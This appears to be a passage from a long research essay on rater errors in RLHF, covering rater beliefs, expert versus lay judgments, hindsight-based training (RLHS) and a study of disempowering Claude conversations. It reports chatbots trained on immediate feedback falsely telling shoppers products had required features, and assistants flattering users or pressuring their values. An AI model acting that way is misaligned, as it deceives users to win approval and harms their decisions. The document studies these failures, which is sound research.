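Lang and Forré suggest learning from mistaken choices by modeling what raters believed they saw. In an early robotics experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knows about the illusion can treat their approval as evidence that they like grasping, and reward grasping instead. But the developer has to learn about the illusion from some other source, because raters who enjoyed watching a hand hover near a ball would have given the same approval. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem of separating what people want from how they go wrong.

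Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how a system behaves could judge it correctly on average without observing anything. Real raters have only rough beliefs about a system, and these beliefs can affect their choices even when they see everything the system does.

### What a rater should believe about the system

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, ask what raters should assume about the system that will learn from their choices. They imagine a rater comparing two drives, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer one far from it. The short drive is better for a perfect driver. But if the trained car will steer imprecisely, rewarding the short drive may lead it to go over the edge, so the rater should choose the longer one.

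They define the ideal beliefs as those that lead raters to make the choices from which training produces the best system it can, given a fixed set of comparisons. These beliefs concern the value of each action, which depends on how well the system will act afterwards. Let δ be the gap between the ideal value of one action in one situation and the value a rater assigns to it. Then

return of the trained system ≥ return of the best achievable system − δ / (1 − γ)

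The return is the total reward the system collects, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose that under the ideal beliefs the cliff road is worth 2 and the long road 5, but a rater who trusts the car values the cliff road at 6. Then δ is 4, the rater picks the cliff road, and the car loses 3 points whenever it reaches that junction. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the total loss is 40, which is for the worst case, where the car faces the same decision at every step. If the car meets the junction only once, at the start, it loses 3. If the rater had valued the cliff road at 4, the mistake would have done no harm, because the long road would still have looked better.

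The proof assumes noiseless choices between single actions, and a system that follows every choice and learns each situation separately. In a neural network, learning about one situation can change behavior in others, so the bound doesn't apply directly to language models.

The standard theory often assumes that raters judge each action as if the system will behave optimally afterwards. According to Dandekar and colleagues, judging this way is the right ideal if comparisons are unlimited and noiseless and the system can learn and carry out any behavior. They tested other cases by simulating raters who trained an agent to cross a grid with two cliff squares. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random.

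| Share of random moves | Average return if raters assume none | Average return if raters know the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Assuming a perfect agent was the wrong ideal for the two clumsier agents, though the difference at 30% is small enough to be uncertain. At 10%, raters who assumed perfection got better results than those with the accurate belief. So knowing the agent's exact failings doesn't always help, and the ideal beliefs may differ from those that are accurate in this simple sense.

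The researchers also tested whether beliefs about a system affect real people's choices. They recruited 259 participants, removed those who failed attention checks, and balanced the three groups, leaving 46 people in each. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with one faster drive and one more cautious drive.

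Participants who saw the crash favored caution more than those who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. This is modest evidence that people consider what a system can do when they choose what it should learn from.

### Facts about the answer and facts about the learner

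So far, an informed rater has needed to know about the answer, its subject or what the system had done. Dandekar and colleagues add what the system will be able to do after training. Whether a rater needs to know this depends on the question. A rater asked which drive was better might correctly choose a fast, legal overtaking maneuver, but if asked which drive a clumsy car should learn from, the same rater might correctly choose the one in which the car stays behind the slow vehicle. The same click can therefore be correct for one question and an error for the other, even though the rater's values and the two drives are the same.

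Similarly, suppose one answer gives the founder a complete new budget that includes shipping, and another tells her which costs to add and how to check the total. If the budget is correct, the first answer may be better. But if a model trained to write complete budgets will often get the arithmetic wrong, an informed rater who is choosing what the model should learn might prefer the second answer.

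Raters can hardly work out the ideal beliefs for themselves, because those beliefs depend on the other comparisons in the dataset, the learning method and the model's limits. The same choice could therefore be right for one training run and wrong for another. Dandekar and colleagues say that finding the ideal beliefs might take an oracle, and they don't propose estimating them. They recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them representative samples of its current behavior. They warn that showing only its successes would manipulate the raters and make their choices less reliable.

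Developers could also ask raters only which output is better and account for the system's limitations on their own. They would still have to give raters enough time to check the output, along with a full record of how the system produced it.

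## Expert and lay judgments of creative writing and medical advice

Developers might ask doctors or trained writers to judge AI answers when ordinary raters lack the skill, and these experts judge some answers differently from lay people. When a doctor disagrees with a patient, it is usually because the doctor knows something the patient would want to know, but a novelist who disagrees with a reader may just have different tastes.

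### Lay approval of doubtful medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions. They had GPT-3, a now-obsolete model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, no or maybe. The researchers classed an answer as high-accuracy if no physician said no and at most two said maybe. They classed the other 44% as low-accuracy.

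In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten questions with one answer apiece. They didn't know who had written the answers, and they imagined having asked the questions themselves.

| Lay participants' rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
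| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than doctors' answers on the first three measures. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not significant (p = 0.094), so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow AI advice more readily than a doctor's. But participants accepted 87% of the answers that physicians had doubted. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, which may partly explain the AI answers' higher ratings.

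One user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 said it might, but that this was "not guaranteed". A doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. A patient who preferred GPT-3's gentler answer would almost certainly change their mind after learning this, since they want the treatment that works. The expert and informed standards therefore agree here, and asking a doctor is much easier than teaching every rater medicine.

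Expert judgment can also support a hedged answer. Another user asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two drugs and a pacemaker, and GPT-3 replied that there was too little research for a definitive answer. The doctor also said that no trial data existed. A rater who preferred an unqualified "it's safe" would be making an error by the expert standard, though that answer might sound more helpful.

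However, the physicians' judgments may have been biased. Three of the four original physicians also rated the doctors' answers, knowing who had written each one, and gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference. The two groups were small and had different members, but the original accuracy labels came from physicians who knew they were grading AI. Some of the answers they doubted may have been better than their labels, and some of the lay approvals may not have been errors.

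### How often physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a much larger set of expert judgments. HealthBench tests AI answers to health questions against written criteria, and physicians say whether an answer meets each one. The dataset contains 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of question, answer and criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

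The physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. They said a criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians' kappa, a score of agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), works out to roughly 0.37.

Missing information contributed more to the disagreement than a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians did. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. For example, if a question about a fever omits the patient's age, doctors have to guess it and may guess differently. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage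 points.

Disagreement was no more common when medicine had no settled answer (13.4%), perhaps because two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that an assistant should mention the uncertainty. Criteria about hedging also produced the least disagreement of HealthBench's seven topics (19.2%), so the expert standard may be more dependable for judging hedges than for judging many other parts of a medical answer. But the categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

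Physicians disagreed more often about emergency referrals (25.8%). Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's creators listed risk tolerance, which is partly a matter of values, among the causes of disagreement. Doctors may also have a reason for caution that patients don't share, because a doctor can be blamed for missing an illness but seldom for recommending an unnecessary visit. Neither medical study measured this defensive caution, but a simple calculation shows how it could affect the count of rater errors.

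Suppose a symptom has a 1% chance of being serious. A patient thinks that missing a serious illness would be as bad as 50 wasted trips to hospital. The expected loss from waiting is 0.01 × 50, or half a wasted trip, so the patient prefers the answer that says to wait a day. A doctor who worries about blame as well as illness might count a missed case as 200 wasted trips. That raises the expected loss from waiting to two trips, so the doctor prefers the answer that says to go now.

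The doctor and the patient both accept the 1% figure. Choosing to wait is an error under this doctor's expert standard but correct under the informed standard, which keeps the patient's values. Developers who want only the medical facts from the doctor could ask for the probability and let the patient decide how much risk to take.

### The same prose before trained and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had trained and untrained readers judge the same pairs of texts. The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing, and the others were 516 college-educated general readers.

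The trained writers also wrote the human texts, which were excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works, except the passages that the writers had to emulate.

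Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer to the author's style. Trained readers never judged their own work. The table gives the share of judgments that favored the AI excerpt, with the study's odds ratio in brackets.

| Comparison | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
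| Closeness to style, prompted AI | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closeness to style, fine-tuned AI | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than the votes do because they divide the odds that an AI excerpt wins by the odds that a human excerpt wins. Exactly one excerpt wins each comparison, so the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If OR is the odds ratio, the AI's share of wins is √OR / (1 + √OR). An odds ratio of 8.16 gives 74%, the probability reported in the paper, and the percentages for prompted AI come from the same formula. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eightfold, but these readers chose the human excerpt for quality less than three times as often as the AI one.

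The disagreement is still large enough to reverse what a model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, prompted AI writing scores 0.30 higher than human writing on quality using the general readers' votes, but 1.02 lower using the trained readers' votes.

It also makes the general readers' error rate depend heavily on what the experts like. As a simplification, suppose the expert verdict always follows the trained readers' majority for each kind of AI. With prompted AI, the human excerpt is then always correct, and 57% of the general readers' votes on quality are errors. With fine-tuned AI, the AI excerpt is always correct, and only 30% are errors. General readers liked AI prose more in the second case, yet they made about half as many errors because most trained readers also preferred it.

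### Poems that lay readers preferred to the originals

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found a similar lay preference in poetry. They asked 696 people to rate ten poems, five by famous poets and five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of other famous poets. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the AI poems averaged 1.05 points higher, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and every AI poem scored above every human one. But ten poems is a small sample, and the human poems tended to be difficult.

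In a separate experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell human poems from AI imitations and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year at most. When they explained their answers, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Porter and Machery suggest that people preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand.

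The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all the poems and disagreed with the ratings. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he calls it "close to being an objective truth" that a real Whitman poem is better than its imitation, but adds that preferring the "cheery, shallow AI poem may be perfectly reasonable". These views are compatible if a poem can be better as poetry even when a particular person would rather read another one.

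### Whether literary training makes a better judge

One argument for literary expertise is that trained readers have more to compare a text with. A phrase is a cliché because many people have used it, so someone who reads little may not recognize it as one. Davis noticed that 43 of the 49 original AI poems used either rhymed couplets or four-line verses with one of two simple rhyme schemes. Few people would notice this repetition from one poem, but it matters for an assistant that writes for millions of users.

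The expert has some facts that could change a lay reader's mind. Showing lay readers the whole collection and asking them to choose again would separate errors under the informed standard from differences in taste.

Another argument is that trained readers seem to recognize something consistently. Their agreement on writing quality had a kappa of 0.41 for prompted AI, compared with 0.08 among general readers. For fine-tuned AI, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12. General readers' low agreement might reflect varied tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues expected, or careless choices. Asking the same people twice would help distinguish the two.

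The trained readers also agreed with one another while their preference moved from human writing to AI, which counts against the suspicion that they were just protecting their profession. They may have disliked prompted AI partly because they recognized it. The more confidently an AI detector flagged an excerpt, the less likely they were to choose it. The density of clichés explained 16.4% of this relationship. The rest might come from other faults in the writing or from prejudice against machines. Lay readers can share that prejudice. Porter and Machery's participants rated poems 0.81 points lower when told that AI had written them than when told a human had.

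Agreement among experts isn't enough to give them authority over other people's taste. The trained readers' kappas were higher than the rough figure of 0.37 for HealthBench's physicians, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. We still have more reason to let physicians overrule patients than to let trained writers overrule lay readers, because physicians and patients both want the patient to get well. Trained writers may agree with each other because they have learned to admire the same books.

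Even a literary education doesn't guarantee such agreement with established opinion. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of an experiment, published in 1929, in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students unsigned poems. Some praised verse that Orwell considered bombast and dismissed a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell thought that most of them would have admired the Donne if they had known who wrote it.

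The main reply to literary experts is that they are not the intended audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their general readers closer than experts to the book-buying public. If the founder wants a poem for her packaging, her customers will read it, and few of them will have studied poetry. A poem they enjoy may be the right one even if an expert finds it trite. But if she wants to enter a poetry competition, the judges are her audience, and their training matters. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution (2024) argues that the public's poor taste hardly makes the poetry result less important.

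Other studies also found that expert and lay readers value different things. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno used 17 measurable text features to model the preferences of each of 101 readers from five earlier experiments, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most to them. The groups largely matched the readers' expertise, even though the method didn't use expertise to form them. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability, varied vocabulary and sentence structure, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm and changes in emotion. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short Spanish stories, similarly found that casual readers emphasized readability and emotional effect more than formal complexity.

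In one of the five experiments, lay readers preferred AI texts in 57.59% of comparisons, while experts in another did so in 2.16%. The lay readers compared film synopses by a small model with those of ordinary writers, whereas the experts compared AI stories with ones from *The New Yorker*, so the gap reflects the texts as well as the readers. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of "good writing" may be an oversimplification. Different preferences alone don't prove this, since doctors and patients also look for different things in a medical answer. Creative writing is harder to judge because readers lack a shared goal, like recovering from an illness, that could settle which preference is better.

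The expert standard therefore changes the status of some lay choices more convincingly than others.

| Lay rater's choice | Expert verdict | Would the expert's knowledge change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong medical advice over correct advice | Error | Almost certainly |
| "It's safe" over "there is too little research" | Error | Probably |
| "Wait a day" over "go to hospital now", at a 1% risk | Error if the doctor is very cautious | Not if the patient accepts the risk |
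| A clichéd poem over a fresher one | Usually an error | Perhaps, after seeing many similar poems |
| An ornate story over a plainer one | Disputed | Perhaps not |

For the last two rows, the question raters are asked also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which excerpt was "better written". If a developer instead asks which text readers would rather read, trained writers have much less reason to overrule the readers' answer.

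### What to do when experts split

Expert judgment can't show which of two raters made an error if the experts also disagree. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so when physicians disagreed, there was usually no majority. Adding experts would break the ties, but the majority of a small panel can still be unreliable.

If 70% of a profession prefers one answer and 30% prefers another, a majority vote of three randomly chosen members will favor the less popular answer with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. So whether a rater has made an error depends on who served on the panel. With nine members, the less popular answer still wins about 10% of the time.

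Reducing each panel to one verdict also exaggerates the consensus. If individual votes split 70 to 30, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred answer a lead of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If we train instead on verdicts from many three-person panels, that answer wins about 78% of them, and its lead grows to 1.29. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full distribution of physicians' votes, so that developers can tell a mistaken answer from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. A lay rater's choice could likewise count as 70% of an error if 30% of experts would have made the same choice.

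But such a split can also arise because individual experts are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement there is inconsistency. Averaging more votes would help if it is mostly inconsistency, but if physicians have different attitudes to risk, averaging would produce a compromise that may suit neither a cautious patient nor a bold one.

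When physicians disagree because a question leaves out something important, the best answer may be to ask for the missing information. But physicians disagreed more often about HealthBench's criteria on seeking more context than about those on any other topic, at a rate of 30.0%.

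## Ratings given before and after the consequences are known

Experts usually judge advice before anyone has followed it. Under the long-run standard, the better answer is the one a person would choose after following the advice. A shopping experiment and a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude both suggest that ratings given before and after the consequences are known can differ sharply, though neither tracked people for long.

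### Foresight value and hindsight value

People who rate advice at the end of a conversation have to predict how the advice will turn out. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, raters often prefer unfinished behavior because they can imagine it ending well, even if it has earned no more reward so far than the alternative. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this reliance on prediction is a weak point in RLHF because the answer being rated can influence the rater's prediction.

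They compare two ways of valuing an answer. The *foresight value* is how well the user expects things to go after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is how well things go on average according to a *world model*, a separate model that predicts the consequences of the user's decision. In slightly simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z; θ)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z; θ)

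Each sum runs over the possible states of the world, s, such as whether a television has the resolution a buyer needs. EU is the expected utility of what the user goes on to do, θ stands for the user's preferences, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. The two values differ only in where the probabilities come from. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs, b, which depend on z and therefore on what the chatbot said. The hindsight value uses the world model's probabilities, P, which depend on its own information, w. If w does not include the conversation, what the chatbot says cannot change P.

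Suppose a buyer needs an 8K television. A suitable one is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. She thinks a particular television has a 40% chance of being 8K, so she expects buying it to be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and would rather buy nothing, which is worth 0. The chatbot then assures her that it is 8K. If she becomes 95% sure, she expects buying it to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The foresight value rises from 0 to 0.90, although the television is the same. If the television is not 8K according to the world model, the hindsight value of the assurance is −1, because she will now buy it.

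A chatbot trained on foresight can therefore raise its score by helping buyers choose well or by making them hopeful about a bad choice. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes for it. Hindsight removes the reward for raising hopes, even if the world model is inaccurate. If the world model mistakenly gives the television a 30% chance of being 8K, the assurance is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and more enthusiasm can't raise that figure. If the world model put the chance above 50%, the false assurance would have a positive value, but the chatbot couldn't have caused that error by being persuasive.

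The protection covers only the prediction of outcomes. Raters still remember the conversation when they rate, so a charming chatbot might get a more forgiving rating for the same bad purchase.

### A shop with no 8K televisions

*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS, is a training procedure based on this idea. Liang and colleagues tested it mainly in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, and their paper appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL in July 2026.

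The procedure starts with a customer talking to a chatbot that has a table of three products, with their prices and eight features each. The customer can't see the features, so they ask about the one they require, then decide to buy one of the products or nothing. Next, the world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the purchase has the required feature, a step that ordinary RLHF skips. The customer gets only some of this information under *partial hindsight* and all of it under *oracle hindsight*. Finally, the customer compares the service of two shops and picks the better one, and these picks become the preference data.

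The researchers scored each decision for *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. The score for a suitable purchase is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

In another example, the customer required 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did. A customer who believes this will probably give a high rating, buy one of the two, and end up with a score of −1. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that none did, so the customer has no reason to buy and gets a score of 0, the best available. A rater who prefers the false answer makes an error under the informed and long-run standards,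 but not under the reflective one.

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell below zero. When training used hindsight feedback instead, both rose. The table shows the final results for the small model Llama-2-7b with PPO, which trains a separate reward model first, and DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the recorded choices. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

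| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, and none scores below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they had called essential, while their average satisfaction was close to the maximum.

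The pattern was similar in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. Training in the shop also slightly affected sycophancy elsewhere. On a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, Llama-3-8b scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

### Simulated raters and real shoppers

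A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the rater and the world model, so no human supplied the training feedback. When the small chatbot model served as its own world model, the PPO version still reached a true utility of 0.12, so the method doesn't seem to need an especially good simulation.

To check the simulated rater, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The model's choice matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a rater who matched the majority 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. The participants also seem to have chosen before learning how their purchases turned out, so the check is better evidence for the simulated immediate feedback than for the simulated hindsight.

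In a separate experiment, 200 people shopped with a chatbot trained by one method or the other. Each person had an assigned requirement, decided whether to buy, and then gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot trained with | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret |
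|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that most buyers regretted trusting and one that served them fairly well. An A/B test based on those ratings would have slightly favored the misleading chatbot. First ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the misleading one.

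Half the participants finished the study in under five minutes, and none of them had to live with a television that disappointed them. Between the two ratings, buyers learned a fact that had been available to the chatbot from the start. Showing them the product table before the first rating would probably have had the same effect. So the experiment supports the informed standard at least as much as the long-run one, and we need other evidence to tell whether living with the consequences adds anything.

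### Thumbs-up votes on real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for regretted advice in real conversations with Claude. They studied *situational disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that don't reflect one's values, or acting against those values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a theory about government surveillance, declares that the user's partner is "toxic", or writes a breakup message for the user to send word for word. They called the disempowerment *actualized* if the conversation also contained signs that the user had adopted the belief or acted on the advice.

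Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, 0.048% showed actualized distortion of beliefs, and 0.018% showed actualized distortion of actions. The researchers point out that even these low rates affect many people at this scale.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The study compared the share of thumbs-ups in each group with the overall share.

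| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above the baseline |
| Signs of value judgments the user didn't really hold | Well below the baseline |
| Signs of actions against the user's values | Well below the baseline |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above the baseline |

The first row fits the complaint in *Position* (2026) that preference labels from a single session overvalue soothing, smooth conversation, even when discomfort or disagreement would do the user more good. The next two rows are less similar to the shoppers' second thoughts than they look, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who sent a message written by Claude and was glad of it would have been less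 likely to be counted. So the low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified these conversations.

The high ratings in the last row have a similar problem, because the signs of adopted beliefs included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which a dissatisfied user is unlikely to write. The table also compares different conversations, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a less accommodating answer. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that people who leave feedback may not be typical users.

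A reward model can also be less biased than such votes. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model apparently hadn't learned to strongly favor them, but using it did little to prevent them either.

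### Harm that the user never discovers

Most users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still expressed those beliefs and no regret, though some had ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble. Their approving votes were correct if the long-run judge is simply the user at a later date, but were errors under the informed standard, assuming these users would have wanted the truth.

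Hidden harm also occurred in the simulated shop. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and Option B had them for $770, while the table didn't specify whether Option C did. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought it. Inspecting the purchase would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable, but it would not have revealed that B cost $180 less. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which may still reward a chatbot for concealing prices.

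Falsely telling the customer that "none of these has adjustable racks" would be worse, since the customer would leave with a score of 0 when 1 was available. In the human experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so this customer would have the same experience as the one who was truthfully told there were no 8K televisions. Likewise, a founder who gives up a good business because an assistant called it hopeless may never learn that it was good, and may remain grateful for the advice.

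A defender of the long-run standard can reply that the consequences include what the person missed. With oracle hindsight, the customer would know about Option B, and someone could show the believers the evidence against their theories. This works well in a shop, where the alternatives are listed in a table. For the founder, somebody would have to estimate what her abandoned business would have earned, and her own experience would no longer be enough to settle the question.

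Users recognize other harms that the developer never learns about. Sharma and colleagues note that people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for methods that track how users' judgments change, because a single rating can mislead when the consequences are delayed. Asking users again later would reveal this unreported regret, but not harm that users haven't recognized.

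### Good advice followed by bad luck

Suppose one answer recommends that the founder insure a shipment and another recommends against it. Insurance costs 1, and there is a 5% chance of losing goods worth 50. The expected cost is 1 with insurance and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 without it, so insuring is the better advice if she wants to minimize the expected cost.

But in 95% of cases the shipment arrives and the insurance turns out to have been a waste of money. Founders who choose between the answers after learning what happened will mostly pick "don't bother", and a reward model trained on their choices will rank the worse advice higher. Judging forecasts after the outcome is known can similarly favor overconfident ones.

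The defender can answer that hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose the rater sees a hundred simulated shipments, of which 95 arrive and five disappear. Insurance costs 100 in total and going without costs 250, so a rater who adds up the costs will choose insurance. *A Regret Minimization Framework* similarly judges an action by how close it is to the best available choice, whatever happens afterwards.

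A judge who sees all hundred shipments would favor the good advice, but waiting for the outcomes is unnecessary because they only teach the judge the odds, which an evidence-relative judge could have known when the assistant answered. Real founders each see only one shipment. Their votes could still help if they reported the size of their gains and losses, because five losses of 50 would outweigh 95 savings of 1.

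### When to ask for the rating

Suppose B's warning about shipping costs leads the founder to postpone her launch. For the first three months she is 1 unit a month worse off than if she had gone ahead, and after that she earns 1 unit a month more. She is 3 units behind after three months, level after six, and 6 ahead after a year. Her vote for the praise in Answer A was therefore correct if we ask her after three months, but an error if we ask after a year. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction also leaves open when to ask.

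Liang and colleagues prove a result about how much a limited horizon can matter. If a judge sees only the first N periods after the decision, the error in comparing two systems is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where the rewards are those possible in a single period, and γ again determines how much later rewards count. The largest difference that two systems could possibly have over an endless future is the same expression without γ^(N+1). So γ^(N+1) is the share of that difference that the judge might miss.

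| Weight of each month relative to the last (γ) | Share the judge might miss after a year | Wait needed to bring it below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 21 months |
| 0.99 | 88% | 229 months, or about 19 years |

These are worst cases, and most advice stops mattering far sooner. But the more someone cares about the distant future, the longer the judge has to wait, and we can't determine from the researchers' result how much anyone should care.

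The date should depend on the kind of decision, perhaps a week for a television and two years for a business plan. Developers should set it before they see any ratings, or they could pick the date that suits them. But no developer will wait two years to train a chatbot, so most long-run judgments would have to come from simulations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture a process with many stages. A business plan has many stages, and a simulation of its second year would mostly be guesswork.

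### Users whose values have changed

Both formulas use the same preferences θ. Liang and colleagues discuss differences between users and suggest tailoring the simulation to each user. The case is harder when the conversation itself has changed the user.

Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who knows that a local forest matters ecologically. An assistant gradually pressures this person into putting economic needs first. The person might then support clearing the forest, watch it happen, and remain satisfied. They have no factual mistake to correct and nothing to regret by their present values. The researchers would still count this as disempowerment, because the judgment doesn't reflect the person's own deeper principles. They found no actualized cases of distorted value judgments in their main sample, but they warn that their method would miss users who never recognized the change.

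If we accept the user's later values, a system can score well by changing what people want, just as a system judged on foresight can score well by changing what they expect. Using the earlier values removes that incentive, but then the judge is just an informed judge who learned the facts late. We would also overrule a founder who used to hate criticism and now appreciates it.

Defenders of the long-run standard could count a later judgment only if the earlier person, told in advance how the assistant would influence them, would have accepted that influence. The founder might agree to a year of honest feedback, but few people would agree to a year of pressure to care less about forests. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that neither changed behavior nor deference is disempowering in itself. But this test requires guessing what someone would have agreed to, and some people might agree to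 a year of flattery.

The regretted messages are a better reason to wait until the consequences are known. Users who had sent Claude's words to partners and relatives later wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had read the words before sending them, so at least some may have discovered what they valued only by acting against it. An informed judge with the user's earlier understanding of their values might have sent the same message. But many of these users had also just been rejected or blocked, or had ended up in a worse quarrel, so it is hard to tell how many would have disowned the message if it had worked.

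## Flattering advice about personal conflicts, judged on reflection

Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel tells only one side of it, and there may be no fact that would show who was right, as the missing shipping costs did in the founder's case. The reflective standard looks well suited to such cases because it requires careful thought but no new facts. In experiments, people rate flattering advice about their conflicts highly, but we know much less about whether they still would after thinking it over.

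### How often models side with the user

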